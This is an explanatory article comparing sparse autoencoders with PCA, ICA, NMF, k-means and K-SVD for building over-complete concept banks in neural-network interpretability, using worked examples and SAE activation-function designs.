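# Sparse autoencoders as concept banks: why over-complete dictionaries are used, why they are fragile, and how simpler decompositions compare

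## What is a concept bank, and what makes one over-complete?

A concept bank is a set of directions in a neural network's internal space, each labeled with the concept it stands for, such as "legal language" or "rabbit ears". Researchers build concept banks to describe in human terms what a network computes between its input and its output. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network with one wide hidden layer that learns to rebuild the larger network's internal vectors from a few active hidden units. A concept bank is over-complete when it has more directions than the space has dimensions, and an SAE can supply many more.

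In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of extracting concepts from text classifiers. Their first choice was non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which works only on vectors without negative entries. For vectors with negative entries, they recommended SAEs, because these "can create over-complete concept banks which are necessary for generative tasks", that is, for explaining models that write text rather than classify it. They also called SAEs "fragile and difficult to implement", and so named independent component analysis (ICA), an older statistical method, as the simplest to apply.

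The advice contains four claims that need separate tests: that explaining generation takes an over-complete bank, that SAEs are fragile, that they are hard to build, and that ICA is the easy alternative. For example, an SAE could be hard to train and still be the only method that works. *ConSim* offers no direct evidence about generation, since its experiments explained classifiers, with at most 500 concepts. Poché and colleagues also conceded that their SAE lacked the latest improvements and that they had probably underestimated the method.

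### From activations to labelled concepts

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. At each layer, it computes a vector of d numbers, called an activation, for every token. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, so an activation is a sum of contributions from earlier layers.

The d coordinates, or neurons, mostly do not carry one concept each. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recounts that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for concepts along arbitrary directions in the space, each of which mixes many neurons. This search assumes the linear representation hypothesis, under which adding a multiple of a concept's direction to the activation should push the model's behaviour towards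 that concept, and projecting the activation onto the direction should roughly measure how strongly the concept is present.

The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, while the weak version covers only some. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak version in experiments that read or alter a model's behaviour along single directions, but they also list counterexamples, including concepts that a network spreads over several interacting subspaces. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. This limits concept banks too, because no single direction in the bank will capture a concept that the network stores in another form.

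One direction proposed as a concept is an atom, and the matrix that holds all the atoms is a dictionary. The dictionary becomes a concept bank once its atoms have labels. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *INTERPRETO*, a software library for explaining language models, set out the usual procedure for a network that has already finished training:

1. Split the network at a chosen layer, run a dataset through the first part and collect the activations. For a classifier the library's authors recommend one activation per text, taken at a special summary token; for a text generator they recommend one per token.
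2. Learn a dictionary from these activations, along with a way to turn any activation into a code and back. The code is the list of coefficients that says how much of each atom the activation contains.
3. Label the atoms. A cheap way is to list the words that excite an atom most. A costlier way is to show a language model the texts on which the atom's coefficient is highest and ask it for a name.
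4. Estimate how much each atom matters to the output, for instance by multiplying its coefficient by the gradient of the output with respect to that coefficient.

*INTERPRETO* demonstrates these methods on an emotion classifier that makes unexplained errors. The words that seem to drive its predictions look plausible, so they don't help explain the errors. The concepts' importance scores suggest that the model does not separate "fear" from "sadness" well, and further checks trace the errors to data sources that number the classes differently.

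Over-completeness arises in the second step, but it adds work to the third, where every atom needs a name. Poché and colleagues noted in *ConSim* that labelling even one concept with a language model takes a lot of computation, and they suspected that interpretation is the bottleneck of the whole approach. Poor labels can make a good dictionary look bad, so comparisons between methods have to evaluate the dictionary and its labels separately.

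### Counting atoms against dimensions

Most of the methods that compete for the second step fit one template:

x ≈ Dz + b

Here x is an activation with d entries, D is a dictionary with d rows and m columns, one per atom, z is the code with m coefficients, and b is a fixed offset, which some methods set to zero. The distance between x and Dz + b is the reconstruction error. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that clustering, principal component analysis, NMF and SAEs all minimise the squared reconstruction error over a dataset and differ in the constraints they put on D and z, so choosing among these methods means choosing among constraints. Clustering, for example, requires each code to use exactly one atom.

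The number of atoms is a separate choice. When m is smaller than d, the dictionary is under-complete and cannot rebuild some activations. For example, two atoms in a three-dimensional space can rebuild only the points on one plane. When m equals d, the dictionary is complete, and if no atom is a linear combination of the others, every activation has exactly one code that rebuilds it perfectly. When m is larger than d, the dictionary is over-complete. If its atoms span the space, it can also rebuild every activation, but in infinitely many ways, because z has more unknowns than there are equations. For example, a dictionary with sixteen times as many atoms as a 768-dimensional space has dimensions gives 12,288 unknown coefficients and only 768 equations, which leaves 11,520 degrees of freedom.

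By this count, the *ConSim* experiments did not use over-complete banks. DistilBERT, one of the models they explained, has 768-dimensional activations, and Llama-3-8B has 4,096-dimensional ones, so a bank of 500 atoms is under-complete for both. Support for the claim that generation needs over-complete banks must therefore come from other work.

Concept banks built without SAEs can also be over-complete. Fel and colleagues pointed out that earlier work on image classifiers extracted a small dictionary for each class, and that these dictionaries combined typically hold more atoms than the layer has dimensions. For example, ten atoms for each of 1,000 classes would make 10,000 atoms, while the last layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, has 2,048 dimensions. The image's class determines which ten atoms to use. Text generators have no short list of classes, so there is no ready-made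 way to divide their activations.

### Superposition

A complete dictionary can already rebuild every activation. The usual reason for using more atoms than dimensions is superposition, the hypothesis that a network itself stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In this literature, "feature" usually means a property of the input that the network represents. Each atom is an analyst's guess at a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the first full statement and a demonstration of the hypothesis, which had circulated for some years.

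"Toy Models of Superposition" describes very small networks trained to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces can fit far more features, because although a space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

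When features overlap, an active feature also produces a weak signal for every feature whose direction it overlaps, which Elhage and colleagues called interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out the smallest case. Two features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share a single number h, which the network sets to the first feature minus the second. A positive h is read as the first feature being on, and a negative h as the second. This reading is wrong only when both features are on and cancel to give h = 0, which happens with probability p². It recovers a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 0.99 when p is 0.01. The best linear reading recovers half the variance for any p. Rare features can therefore be read accurately from a shared dimension, but only by a method that applies a threshold, as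 this one does at zero.

Researchers have not settled whether large trained networks behave this way. *Representational Capacity* (2026), a study of how many features language models can hold, takes SAE results as direct evidence that they do, because researchers have extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, whose activations have orders of magnitude fewer dimensions. Barez and colleagues instead regard superposition in large language models as an unproven hypothesis, because dictionary learning can return interpretable atoms even where there is no superposition, and neurons can respond to several things for other reasons. Shi and colleagues give one such reason. If a network stores two features in perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the feature directions don't overlap.

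The sceptics have the stronger argument here. Whoever trains an SAE chooses its number of atoms, so the size of the bank cannot by itself measure how many features the network holds. Because over-completeness is a property of the dictionary and superposition is a property of the network, an analyst can fit an over-complete dictionary to a network without superposition. An analyst can also fit an under-complete dictionary to a network with a lot of superposition, but the bank will then have to merge some concepts and omit others. The claim that generation requires an over-complete bank is a claim about the network.

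### Three atoms in a plane

Even if the hypothesis is right, the infinitely many codes are a practical difficulty for an analyst with an over-complete dictionary. For example, a dictionary in the plane might have the unit-length atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The sum of the first two atoms equals the activation (1, 1), and so does √2 times the third. More generally, the code (1 − t/√2, 1 − t/√2, t) reconstructs this activation exactly for every value of t.

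The codes rebuild the same point, but they explain it differently. Let the first atom stand for "French", the second for "law" and the third for "French law". One code describes the activation as two concepts that happen to occur together, another as a single compound concept, and the rest as some blend. Nothing in the activation settles which is right. An over-complete dictionary therefore needs a further rule for choosing a code, and different rules choose differently:

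| Code | Non-zero coefficients | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0, √2) | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| (½, ½, 1/√2) | 3 | 1.71 | 1 |

Choosing the code with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, a rule often used in statistics, gives the last row, where every atom is active. In a bank of thousands of atoms, such a code would be unreadable. Sparsity means choosing a code with few non-zero coefficients, which gives the second row. A standard measure of sparsity, called L0, is the average number of non-zero coefficients per code over many activations.

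The rule is based on the assumption that a given piece of text expresses only a small fraction of all possible concepts. If that holds, sparsity can make it possible to recover the true code exactly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, cite a classical theorem from signal recovery. For a suitably built dictionary, if the true code has at most k non-zero coefficients, then it is the code with the smallest sum of absolute values that reproduces the input, as long as the number of dimensions d is at least of the order of k log(m/k), where m is the size of the bank. The number of dimensions therefore has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of concepts active at once, but only logarithmically with the size of the bank.

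The sparsity rule can also mislead. In this example, it selects "French law" because that takes one coefficient instead of two, and it would do so even if the network handled French and law separately. The rule also makes the code a non-linear function of the activation, a general property of sparse coding that *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) notes for colours in three dimensions. The point (1, 0) has the code (1, 0, 0) and the point (0, 1) has the code (0, 1, 0), but their sum, (1, 1), has the code (0, 0, √2), which uses neither of the original atoms.

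Most activations do not lie exactly along one atom. Rebuilding (1, 0.2) without error takes two atoms, and any two of the three will do, so counting nonzero coefficients does not determine which pair to use. Minimising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values selects 0.8 of the first atom and 0.28 of the third. Alternatively, the analyst can use the first atom alone and accept an error of 0.2. Practical methods constantly trade error against sparsity, and the relative weight they give the two changes which concepts appear in an explanation.

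One can check every combination of three atoms by hand, but there are 166 million ways to pick three atoms from 1,000. *Sparse and silent coding in neural circuits* (2010) points out that finding the sparsest code is, in general, an NP-hard problem, and nobody knows an efficient exact method for such problems. Practical methods approximate the sparsest code, and an SAE does this with an encoder trained to produce a code in a single pass.

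The discussion so far has assumed a fixed dictionary D, but an analyst who starts from activations has to learn D along with the codes. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) stress that many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well. Choosing the atoms is therefore a larger part of the problem than choosing a code for fixed atoms, and the claim that SAEs are fragile is about the choice of atoms.

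## How do PCA, ICA, NMF and clustering build a concept bank?

Statisticians and engineers had several ways of learning a dictionary D and codes z long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Because these methods have a reputation for simplicity, it is tempting to assume that they only produce small banks. Some of them do have to stop at d atoms, the number of dimensions of an activation, but others can go past it:

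| Method | Constraint on the atoms | Constraint on the code | Largest possible bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, SVD | Mutually perpendicular | None | d atoms |
| Standard ICA | Linearly independent | Coefficients statistically independent | d atoms |
| NMF | No negative entries | No negative coefficients | No fixed limit |
| Semi-NMF | None | No negative coefficients | No fixed limit |
| k-means | Each atom is the average of a cluster | One coefficient equal to 1, the rest 0 | One atom per distinct activation |
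| K-SVD | Unit length | At most k non-zero coefficients | No fixed limit |

A small dataset shows what these constraints do. It uses the same three atoms in the plane as before: (1, 0) for "French", (0, 1) for "law" and (1, 1)/√2 for "French law". Each activation contains exactly one atom, at strength 1 or 2, and all six combinations are equally common. The activations are therefore (1, 0) and (2, 0) for French, (0, 1) and (0, 2) for law, and (0.71, 0.71) and (1.41, 1.41) for French law. An ideal bank would have one atom for each concept.

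### PCA and SVD

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the m perpendicular directions that minimise the squared reconstruction error, with the offset b set to the average activation. These atoms are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. The first is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later atom is the direction with the most remaining variance that is perpendicular to the earlier ones. A space of d dimensions has at most d perpendicular directions, so the bank can contain at most d atoms. To encode a new activation, one subtracts the average and takes the inner product of the result with each atom, which is a single matrix multiplication.

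Singular value decomposition (SVD) factors the matrix of activations, one per row, as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the atoms and the rows of UΣ are the codes. Applied to centred activations, SVD gives the PCA solution. Researchers who list SVD separately from PCA, as Poché and colleagues did in *ConSim*, usually mean SVD without centring.

No dictionary of the same size has a lower squared error than PCA's, a result that Fel and colleagues cite as the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem. Rerunning PCA on the same data also gives the same atoms, apart from their signs, unless two directions have exactly equal variance. But the atoms can change when PCA is run on a different sample. Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from different subsets of the images in each class and measured how much the matched atoms disagreed. For ResNet50, the disagreement score was 0.38 for PCA, 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for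 k-means.

On the six activations, PCA's first atom is (1, −1)/√2. Its coefficient is positive for French, negative for law and zero for French law. The second atom is (1, 1)/√2, which is the direction of French law only because the example is symmetric. Its coefficient is 0.21 for a strong example of French and −0.21 for a weak example of French law, so it mostly measures how strong an activation is, regardless of concept. Together the two atoms rebuild all six activations perfectly, but neither picks out any of the three concepts. SVD without centring finds the same two directions in the opposite order, and all six activations then have a positive coefficient on the first.

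The perpendicularity constraint is part of the problem, because the directions for "French" and "French law" lie at 45 degrees to each other and so can't both be atoms. Fel and colleagues point out that PCA can also miss a concept that is present in every example, such as a dog's head in pictures of dogs, because that concept adds nothing to the variance. They add that PCA's reconstructions can contain negative values at layers where the network never produces any.

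### ICA

PCA's coefficients are uncorrelated. ICA requires them to be statistically independent, which is a stronger condition: knowing one coefficient gives no information about the others. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) illustrates the problem with two microphones that pick up two sounds at once, where the task is to recover each sound from the mixed recordings. In a concept bank, the activation's coordinates correspond to the recordings and the concepts to the sounds.

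ICA is usually computed in two stages. The first, called whitening, centres the activations and rescales them to have the same variance in every direction. The second rotates the result until the distributions of the coefficients are as far as possible from a Gaussian, or bell curve. A sum of independent quantities is normally closer to Gaussian than the quantities themselves, so the least Gaussian directions are the best candidates for unmixed sources. Rotation does not change the reconstruction error, so that error plays no part in the second stage. Encoding an activation x takes as little computation as with PCA. The coefficients are z = W(x − μ), where μ is the average activation and W is the learned matrix.

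Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, state the classical condition for a unique answer. If there are no more sources than dimensions, the data determine the atoms if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. Even then, no amount of data can determine the atoms' order or scale. With two Gaussian sources, the second stage cannot recover their atoms, because whitened Gaussian data have the same distribution after any rotation.

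With enough data, then, rerunning ICA should return the same bank if the concepts are independent. In text they often aren't; "French" and "Paris", for example, tend to occur together. ICA still returns a bank in such cases, but the theorem no longer applies, and the search for the best rotation may give different results from different random starts.

The six activations violate ICA's assumptions in two ways. They contain three concepts, but standard ICA can return at most two atoms for data in a plane. The concepts are also not independent, because they exclude one another. If "French" is active, "law" is not.

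Statisticians have extended ICA to more sources than dimensions. *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) presents a method that can recover at most p(p + 1)/2 atoms in p dimensions, which is three atoms in a plane and 295,296 in a space of 768 dimensions. But inverting a matrix no longer gives the code for an activation. As with any over-complete dictionary, the analyst needs a further rule to choose one, so ICA loses much of the simplicity that made it attractive.

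Poché and colleagues ran ICA using FastICA from the scikit-learn library, with default settings except for the number of atoms. Some of their ICA and NMF runs timed out when they asked for many concepts.

### NMF and semi-NMF

NMF minimises the same squared error as PCA, but allows no negative numbers in the atoms or the codes. The atoms therefore cannot cancel one another, so they tend to stand for parts of things. *Algorithms, Initializations, and Convergence for the Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) gives two examples. NMF finds groups of related terms in a table of word counts from medical abstracts, and it finds ears, noses, mouths and hairlines in pictures of faces.

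With two atoms, NMF recovers more of the concepts in the six activations than PCA does. Its atoms must point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), because no other pair of non-negative atoms can rebuild both French and law exactly. "French" and "law" therefore each get their own atom, while "French law" is represented only as equal amounts of the two.

Using three atoms doesn't solve this by itself. Two atoms already rebuild everything, so the third can point in any non-negative direction without changing the error. Likewise, in higher dimensions, d atoms, one for each neuron, can always rebuild non-negative activations perfectly. NMF therefore needs a penalty on the size of the coefficients to learn anything from atoms beyond the first d. In the example, with atoms of unit length, rebuilding a strength-1 activation of French law takes coefficients that sum to 1.41 if the bank has only "French" and "law",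 but a single coefficient of 1 if it also has "French law", so the penalty is lower with the correct third atom.

In practice NMF has two more drawbacks. The first is that it needs activations without negative entries, but most layers of a language model produce some. Barez and colleagues warn that preprocessing the activations to remove negative values may distort the structure of the space. Poché and colleagues instead added a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to DistilBERT and T5 just before the layer they wanted to study, and then fine-tuned the networks for their tasks. The resulting bank describes the altered network, which may not store its concepts in the same way as the original. They used Llama-3-8B through prompts, without modifying or fine-tuning it, so they have no NMF results for it.

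The second drawback of NMF is that encoding takes more computation. PCA and ICA encode each new activation by matrix multiplication, whereas NMF has to solve an optimisation problem, searching for the non-negative code with the smallest error while D stays fixed. Each problem is easy, but a text generator produces an activation for every token, so encoding a million tokens means solving a million problems.

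Semi-NMF removes the first drawback by allowing negative numbers in the data and the atoms while keeping the codes non-negative. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) applies it for this reason, and encodes a new activation x by solving

minimise ‖x − Dz‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_m), with every coefficient at least 0

The number λ sets the balance between sparsity and error.

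This freedom lets more dictionaries fit the data equally well. On the six activations, semi-NMF with two atoms and no penalty can use (1, 0) and (0, 1), but (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1) rebuild the data just as well, as do infinitely many other pairs. Non-negative codes also give a reason for over-completeness that is unrelated to superposition. Non-negative combinations of two atoms cover only a wedge of the plane, so reaching every point takes at least three atoms, or at least d + 1 in d dimensions.

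Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, used semi-NMF on the neurons inside language models' multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Starting from random numbers, they alternated between solving for the best atoms given the codes and multiplying each coefficient by a non-negative factor, which keeps it non-negative. They also kept only the largest entries of each atom, so that each concept involves a limited group of neurons. Their banks had 100 to 400 atoms, far fewer than the 3,072 neurons in one MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, their smallest model, so the banks were not over-complete.

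The researchers chose that limit; the method does not impose it. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) fitted semi-NMF with 2,000 atoms to the 768-dimensional activations of DINOv2, an image model, using gradient descent with a penalty on the coefficients. When they matched the atoms from separate runs, the average cosine similarity was 0.925, where 1 means identical directions. This is good agreement for a method that starts from random numbers, but some of it may be due to near-duplicate atoms. The most similar pair in the bank had a cosine similarity of 0.999, and a bank with many near-duplicates would offer several good matches for the same atom.

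### k-means

K-means clustering puts the tightest constraint on the code, in which one coefficient equals 1 and all the others are 0. The algorithm starts from provisional centres, assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the activations assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The final centres are the atoms, and encoding a new activation means finding the nearest one.

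With three centres, k-means can separate all three concepts in the example, although the space has only two dimensions. The best centres are (1.5, 0), (0, 1.5) and (1.06, 1.06). But the code doesn't record strength, so k-means rebuilds strong and weak examples of "French" as the same point, and every activation has an error of 0.5.

Rerunning k-means may give a different answer, even on data this simple. Suppose the algorithm starts from one example of each concept: (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0.71, 0.71). The weak example of law, (0, 1), is closer to (0.71, 0.71) than to (0, 2), so it joins the French law group. It is still closest to that group after the centres move, so the algorithm stops. The final bank has one atom for "French", one for strong examples of "law", and one that mixes "French law" with weak examples of "law". Its total squared error is 1.75, compared with 1.5 for the best solution.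 Analysts usually run k-means from several starting points and keep the result with the smallest error, which makes a poor solution less likely but does not rule it out.

The number of centres can be far larger than d. Fel, Lubana and colleagues computed 32,000 centres for their image models, which is about 42 times the number of dimensions for DINOv2. However, they used the centres to build another method's atoms, not as concepts themselves.

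The main limitation of k-means is that it cannot combine atoms. Fel and colleagues made this objection in their earlier comparison, though they credited the method with reconstructions that stay close to real activations. If 20 concepts can each be present or absent independently, k-means would need 1,048,576 centres to distinguish every combination, while a method that adds atoms together would need 20 atoms. This makes k-means a poor fit for text, where a single token may involve a language, a topic, a tone and a grammatical role at once.

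### K-SVD and orthogonal matching pursuit

K-SVD relaxes the constraint of k-means. It lets a code use up to k atoms and gives each of them any coefficient. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, write the objective as

minimise ‖X − DZ‖² over D and Z, with atoms of unit length and at most k non-zero coefficients in each code

Here X holds the activations as columns and Z holds their codes. With k = 1 and three atoms, the best solution's atoms are the three concept directions, and it reconstructs the six activations without error using coefficients of 1 or 2. Like k-means, K-SVD can therefore identify all three concepts, and it can also record their strength.

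The algorithm alternates between two steps. The encoding step keeps the dictionary fixed and computes a sparse code for each activation. The update step revises one atom at a time. It takes the activations that use that atom, subtracts what the other atoms contribute, and applies SVD to what is left. The leading direction becomes the new atom, and the SVD also gives its new coefficients.

The encoding step can only approximate the best sparse code, and a common way to do so is orthogonal matching pursuit. Take the activation (1, 0.6) and the three atoms of the example, and allow two atoms in the code:

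1. Pick the atom that matches best, meaning the one with the largest inner product with the activation. The inner products are 1 for "French", 0.6 for "law" and 1.13 for "French law", so the algorithm picks "French law".
2. Refit. The best coefficient for this atom alone is 1.13, which rebuilds the activation as (0.8, 0.8).
3. Subtract. This leaves a remainder of (0.2, −0.2).
4. Repeat with the remainder. The inner products are now 0.2, −0.2 and 0, so the algorithm picks "French". It then refits both chosen atoms together and gets 0.4 of "French" and 0.85 of "French law", which rebuild the activation exactly.

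Some versions ignore the sign of the inner product, so "French" and "law" would tie in the last round. Plain matching pursuit, which Valentin and colleagues chose for its speed, skips the joint refit. It would keep the coefficient of 1.13 for "French law", add 0.2 of "French", and end with an error of 0.2.

The procedure is greedy, because it never removes an atom it has picked. If the network had really combined 1 of "French" with 0.6 of "law", the code above would be wrong even though it has no reconstruction error and uses just as many atoms. Valentin and colleagues cite a guarantee that orthogonal matching pursuit recovers the true code if the number of active atoms is less than ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ is the coherence of the dictionary, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. The three atoms have a coherence of 0.71, which gives a bound of 1.2, so recovery is guaranteed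 only when one atom is active.

Recovery can be guaranteed for more active atoms in higher-dimensional spaces. Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, has 2,304-dimensional activations. A very large bank in that space could have a coherence as low as about 1/48, which would guarantee recovery of up to 24 active atoms. This is a worst-case guarantee, so codes with more active atoms may still be recoverable. However, Valentin and colleagues found that K-SVD tends to produce dictionaries with high coherence, for which the guarantee covers far fewer active atoms.

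Orthogonal matching pursuit also works with a dictionary from any other source. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) used it with CLIP, a model that places images and texts in the same space. Their atoms were the vectors for short descriptions such as "distinctive white stripes above eyes", so every atom had a label from the start. The algorithm expressed each image as a weighted sum of these atoms. They tuned the number of non-zero coefficients between 650 and the size of the whole bank, so the codes were not very sparse. They showed people only the few concepts that contributed most to each prediction.

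K-SVD is not guaranteed to find the same dictionary when rerun. Convergence proofs exist for methods that alternate in this way, but Valentin and colleagues note that their assumptions typically fail in practice. Speed was long the more pressing problem, and they say earlier versions had handled only hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of samples. Their version computes the inner products between atoms once and reuses them for every activation. It also updates many atoms in parallel, a slight departure from the original algorithm. These changes cut the running time from weeks to minutes on datasets with millions of activations.

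Learning a dictionary requires sufficient data, even when computation is faster. Valentin and colleagues cite a result that, for Gaussian codes and noise, the minimum number of samples needed to identify a dictionary grows with the square of the number of atoms. Under those assumptions, doubling the number of atoms in a bank requires about four times as many activations.

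## How does a sparse autoencoder build a concept bank?

An SAE learns an encoder together with the dictionary, and uses it in place of the separate search that NMF and K-SVD run for every activation. The main kinds of SAE differ in how the encoder turns a full list of numbers into a sparse one.

### One pass through the network

For an activation x with d entries and a dictionary D with m atoms, a typical SAE computes

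z = σ(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here W is a matrix with one row per latent, c holds one bias per latent, and σ is the activation function, which sets most of the coefficients to zero. The computation has four steps:

1. Subtract the offset b from the activation.
2. Take the inner product of the result with each row of W and add that latent's bias. This gives m numbers, the pre-activations.
3. Apply σ to the pre-activations to get the code z.
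4. Multiply each atom by its coefficient, add up the results and add b back. The sum is the rebuilt activation x̂.

Each latent therefore has two directions: its row of W, which determines when it activates, and its atom, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16,896 latents on 768-dimensional activations from GPT-2 Small, so W and D each had about 13 million weights.

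In the original design σ is a ReLU, and training minimises the average over many activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_m)

The second term is an L1 penalty, a charge of λ per unit of coefficient. Gradient descent processes the activations in batches and after each batch shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. Let r = x − x̂ be the part of the activation that the reconstruction missed, and η the step size. For a single activation, an active latent j with atom d_j and encoder row w_j changes as follows:

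d_j ← d_j + 2η z_j r

w_j ← w_j + η(2 d_j·r − λ)(x − b)

Each training step moves a latent's atom towards the part of the activation that the reconstruction missed, in proportion to the latent's coefficient. It moves the latent's encoder row towards the activation if a larger coefficient would reduce the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the sparsity penalty, and away from it otherwise. An activation doesn't update latents whose coefficient is zero. If a latent's coefficient is zero for every activation, training stops updating it and it becomes a dead latent.

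The L1 penalty can also be reduced without making the coefficients any sparser. Halving W and c while doubling the atoms leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty. The usual remedy is to keep every atom at length 1. *Llama Scope* (2024), a project that trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, rescaled the atoms after each batch. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative that multiplies each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its atom.

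### ReLU and shrinkage

The three atoms (1, 0) for "French", (0, 1) for "law" and (1, 1)/√2 for "French law" show what the activation function does. Suppose the atoms are also the rows of W, and b is zero. For the activation (1, 1), the pre-activations are then 1, 1 and 1.41.

| Activation function | Code | Rebuilt activation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | (1, 1, 1.41) | (2, 2) | 1.41 |
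| ReLU, bias of −1 on each latent | (0, 0, 0.41) | (0.29, 0.29) | 1 |
| TopK with k = 1 | (0, 0, 1.41) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.2 | (0, 0, 1.41) | (1, 1) | 0 |

Without a bias, all three latents are active and the reconstruction is twice as long as it should be, because the code includes the same content twice, once as the separate concepts "French" and "law" and once as the compound "French law". A bias of −1 sets the coefficients of "French" and "law" to zero, but it also lowers the coefficient of "French law" by 1. The remaining concept is suitable, but its coefficient is much too small, an error known as shrinkage.

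The L1 penalty causes shrinkage even if the encoder is perfect. If an activation consists of one unit-length atom at strength s, the best coefficient z minimises (s − z)² + λz, which gives z = s − λ/2. Because the penalty subtracts the same amount from every such coefficient, weak concepts lose the largest share of their strength, and those below λ/2 get a coefficient of zero.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) tested trained SAEs for shrinkage. They kept the latents that the encoder had activated and searched for the coefficients that minimized reconstruction error. In ReLU SAEs the coefficients rose on average, as they should if the sparsity penalty had pushed them down. This correction closed only part of the gap to their TopK design, so ReLU SAEs must have other faults besides shrinkage.

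### TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK

TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents, so the L1 penalty is unnecessary and the loss is just the reconstruction error. In the test by Gao and colleagues, the corrected coefficients of TopK SAEs showed no upward bias. Researchers can also choose L0 directly, whereas with ReLU they have to try several values of λ to get the desired sparsity. TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs at the same L0, and the difference grew with the number of latents.

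The fixed count is also TopK's main weakness. A comma gets as many active latents as a word with several layers of meaning, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably suboptimal. They also found that a TopK SAE overfits to its k. Allowing slightly more than k active latents after training lowers the error, but allowing many more raises it substantially.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ. The coefficient is zero if the pre-activation is below θ and equals the pre-activation if it is above. In a ReLU SAE, the bias that screens out weak, spurious pre-activations also changes the size of the genuine ones. JumpReLU's threshold screens out the weak ones without changing the rest, so it avoids shrinkage. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary from token to token and doesn't require sorting.

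Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty of λ for each non-zero coefficient, whatever its size. This penalty is harder to use than L1 because a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves every code in the batch unchanged, so the gradient with respect to the threshold is zero. But the average loss over all possible activations does change smoothly. Raising a threshold slightly removes the coefficients just above it, and each removal lowers the penalty by λ but usually adds some error. The researchers estimated this trade-off from the activations whose pre-activations fell within a narrow window around the threshold. Training raises the threshold when the penalty would fall by more than the error would rise, and lowers it when the penalty would fall by less.

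JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 latents reconstructed Gemma 2 9B's activations at least as well as TopK SAEs of the same sparsity, and often slightly better. The latents of both were about equally easy for people and language models to interpret. Both kinds of SAE had some latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens. These tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the bank, or fewer than 80 latents.

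With JumpReLU, as with ReLU, the researcher can control sparsity only through λ. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) calls this a major drawback because reaching a particular L0 takes extensive tuning. BatchTopK restores direct control over the average number of non-zero coefficients per token, while letting the number vary between tokens. In a batch of B activations, it keeps the B × k largest pre-activations, wherever they occur. With 4,096 activations and k = 32, for example, it keeps 131,072, and some tokens get far more than 32. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports better reconstruction than TopK at the same average sparsity. It did not test whether people can interpret the latents, but predicts little difference from TopK because the two designs are so similar.

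If analysts applied the batch rule after training, the code for a text would depend on which other texts were in its batch. A trained BatchTopK SAE therefore uses JumpReLU with a single threshold for all latents, as Barez and colleagues explain.

### Predicting a code instead of solving for it

With any of these activation functions, the encoder is one linear map followed by one simple non-linear step. It uses what it learned in training to predict a code for each activation, instead of searching for the best one. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the effort of training is spread over all later uses. The amortisation gap is the difference between the predicted code and the best code for the same dictionary. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return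 an optimal code for every activation.

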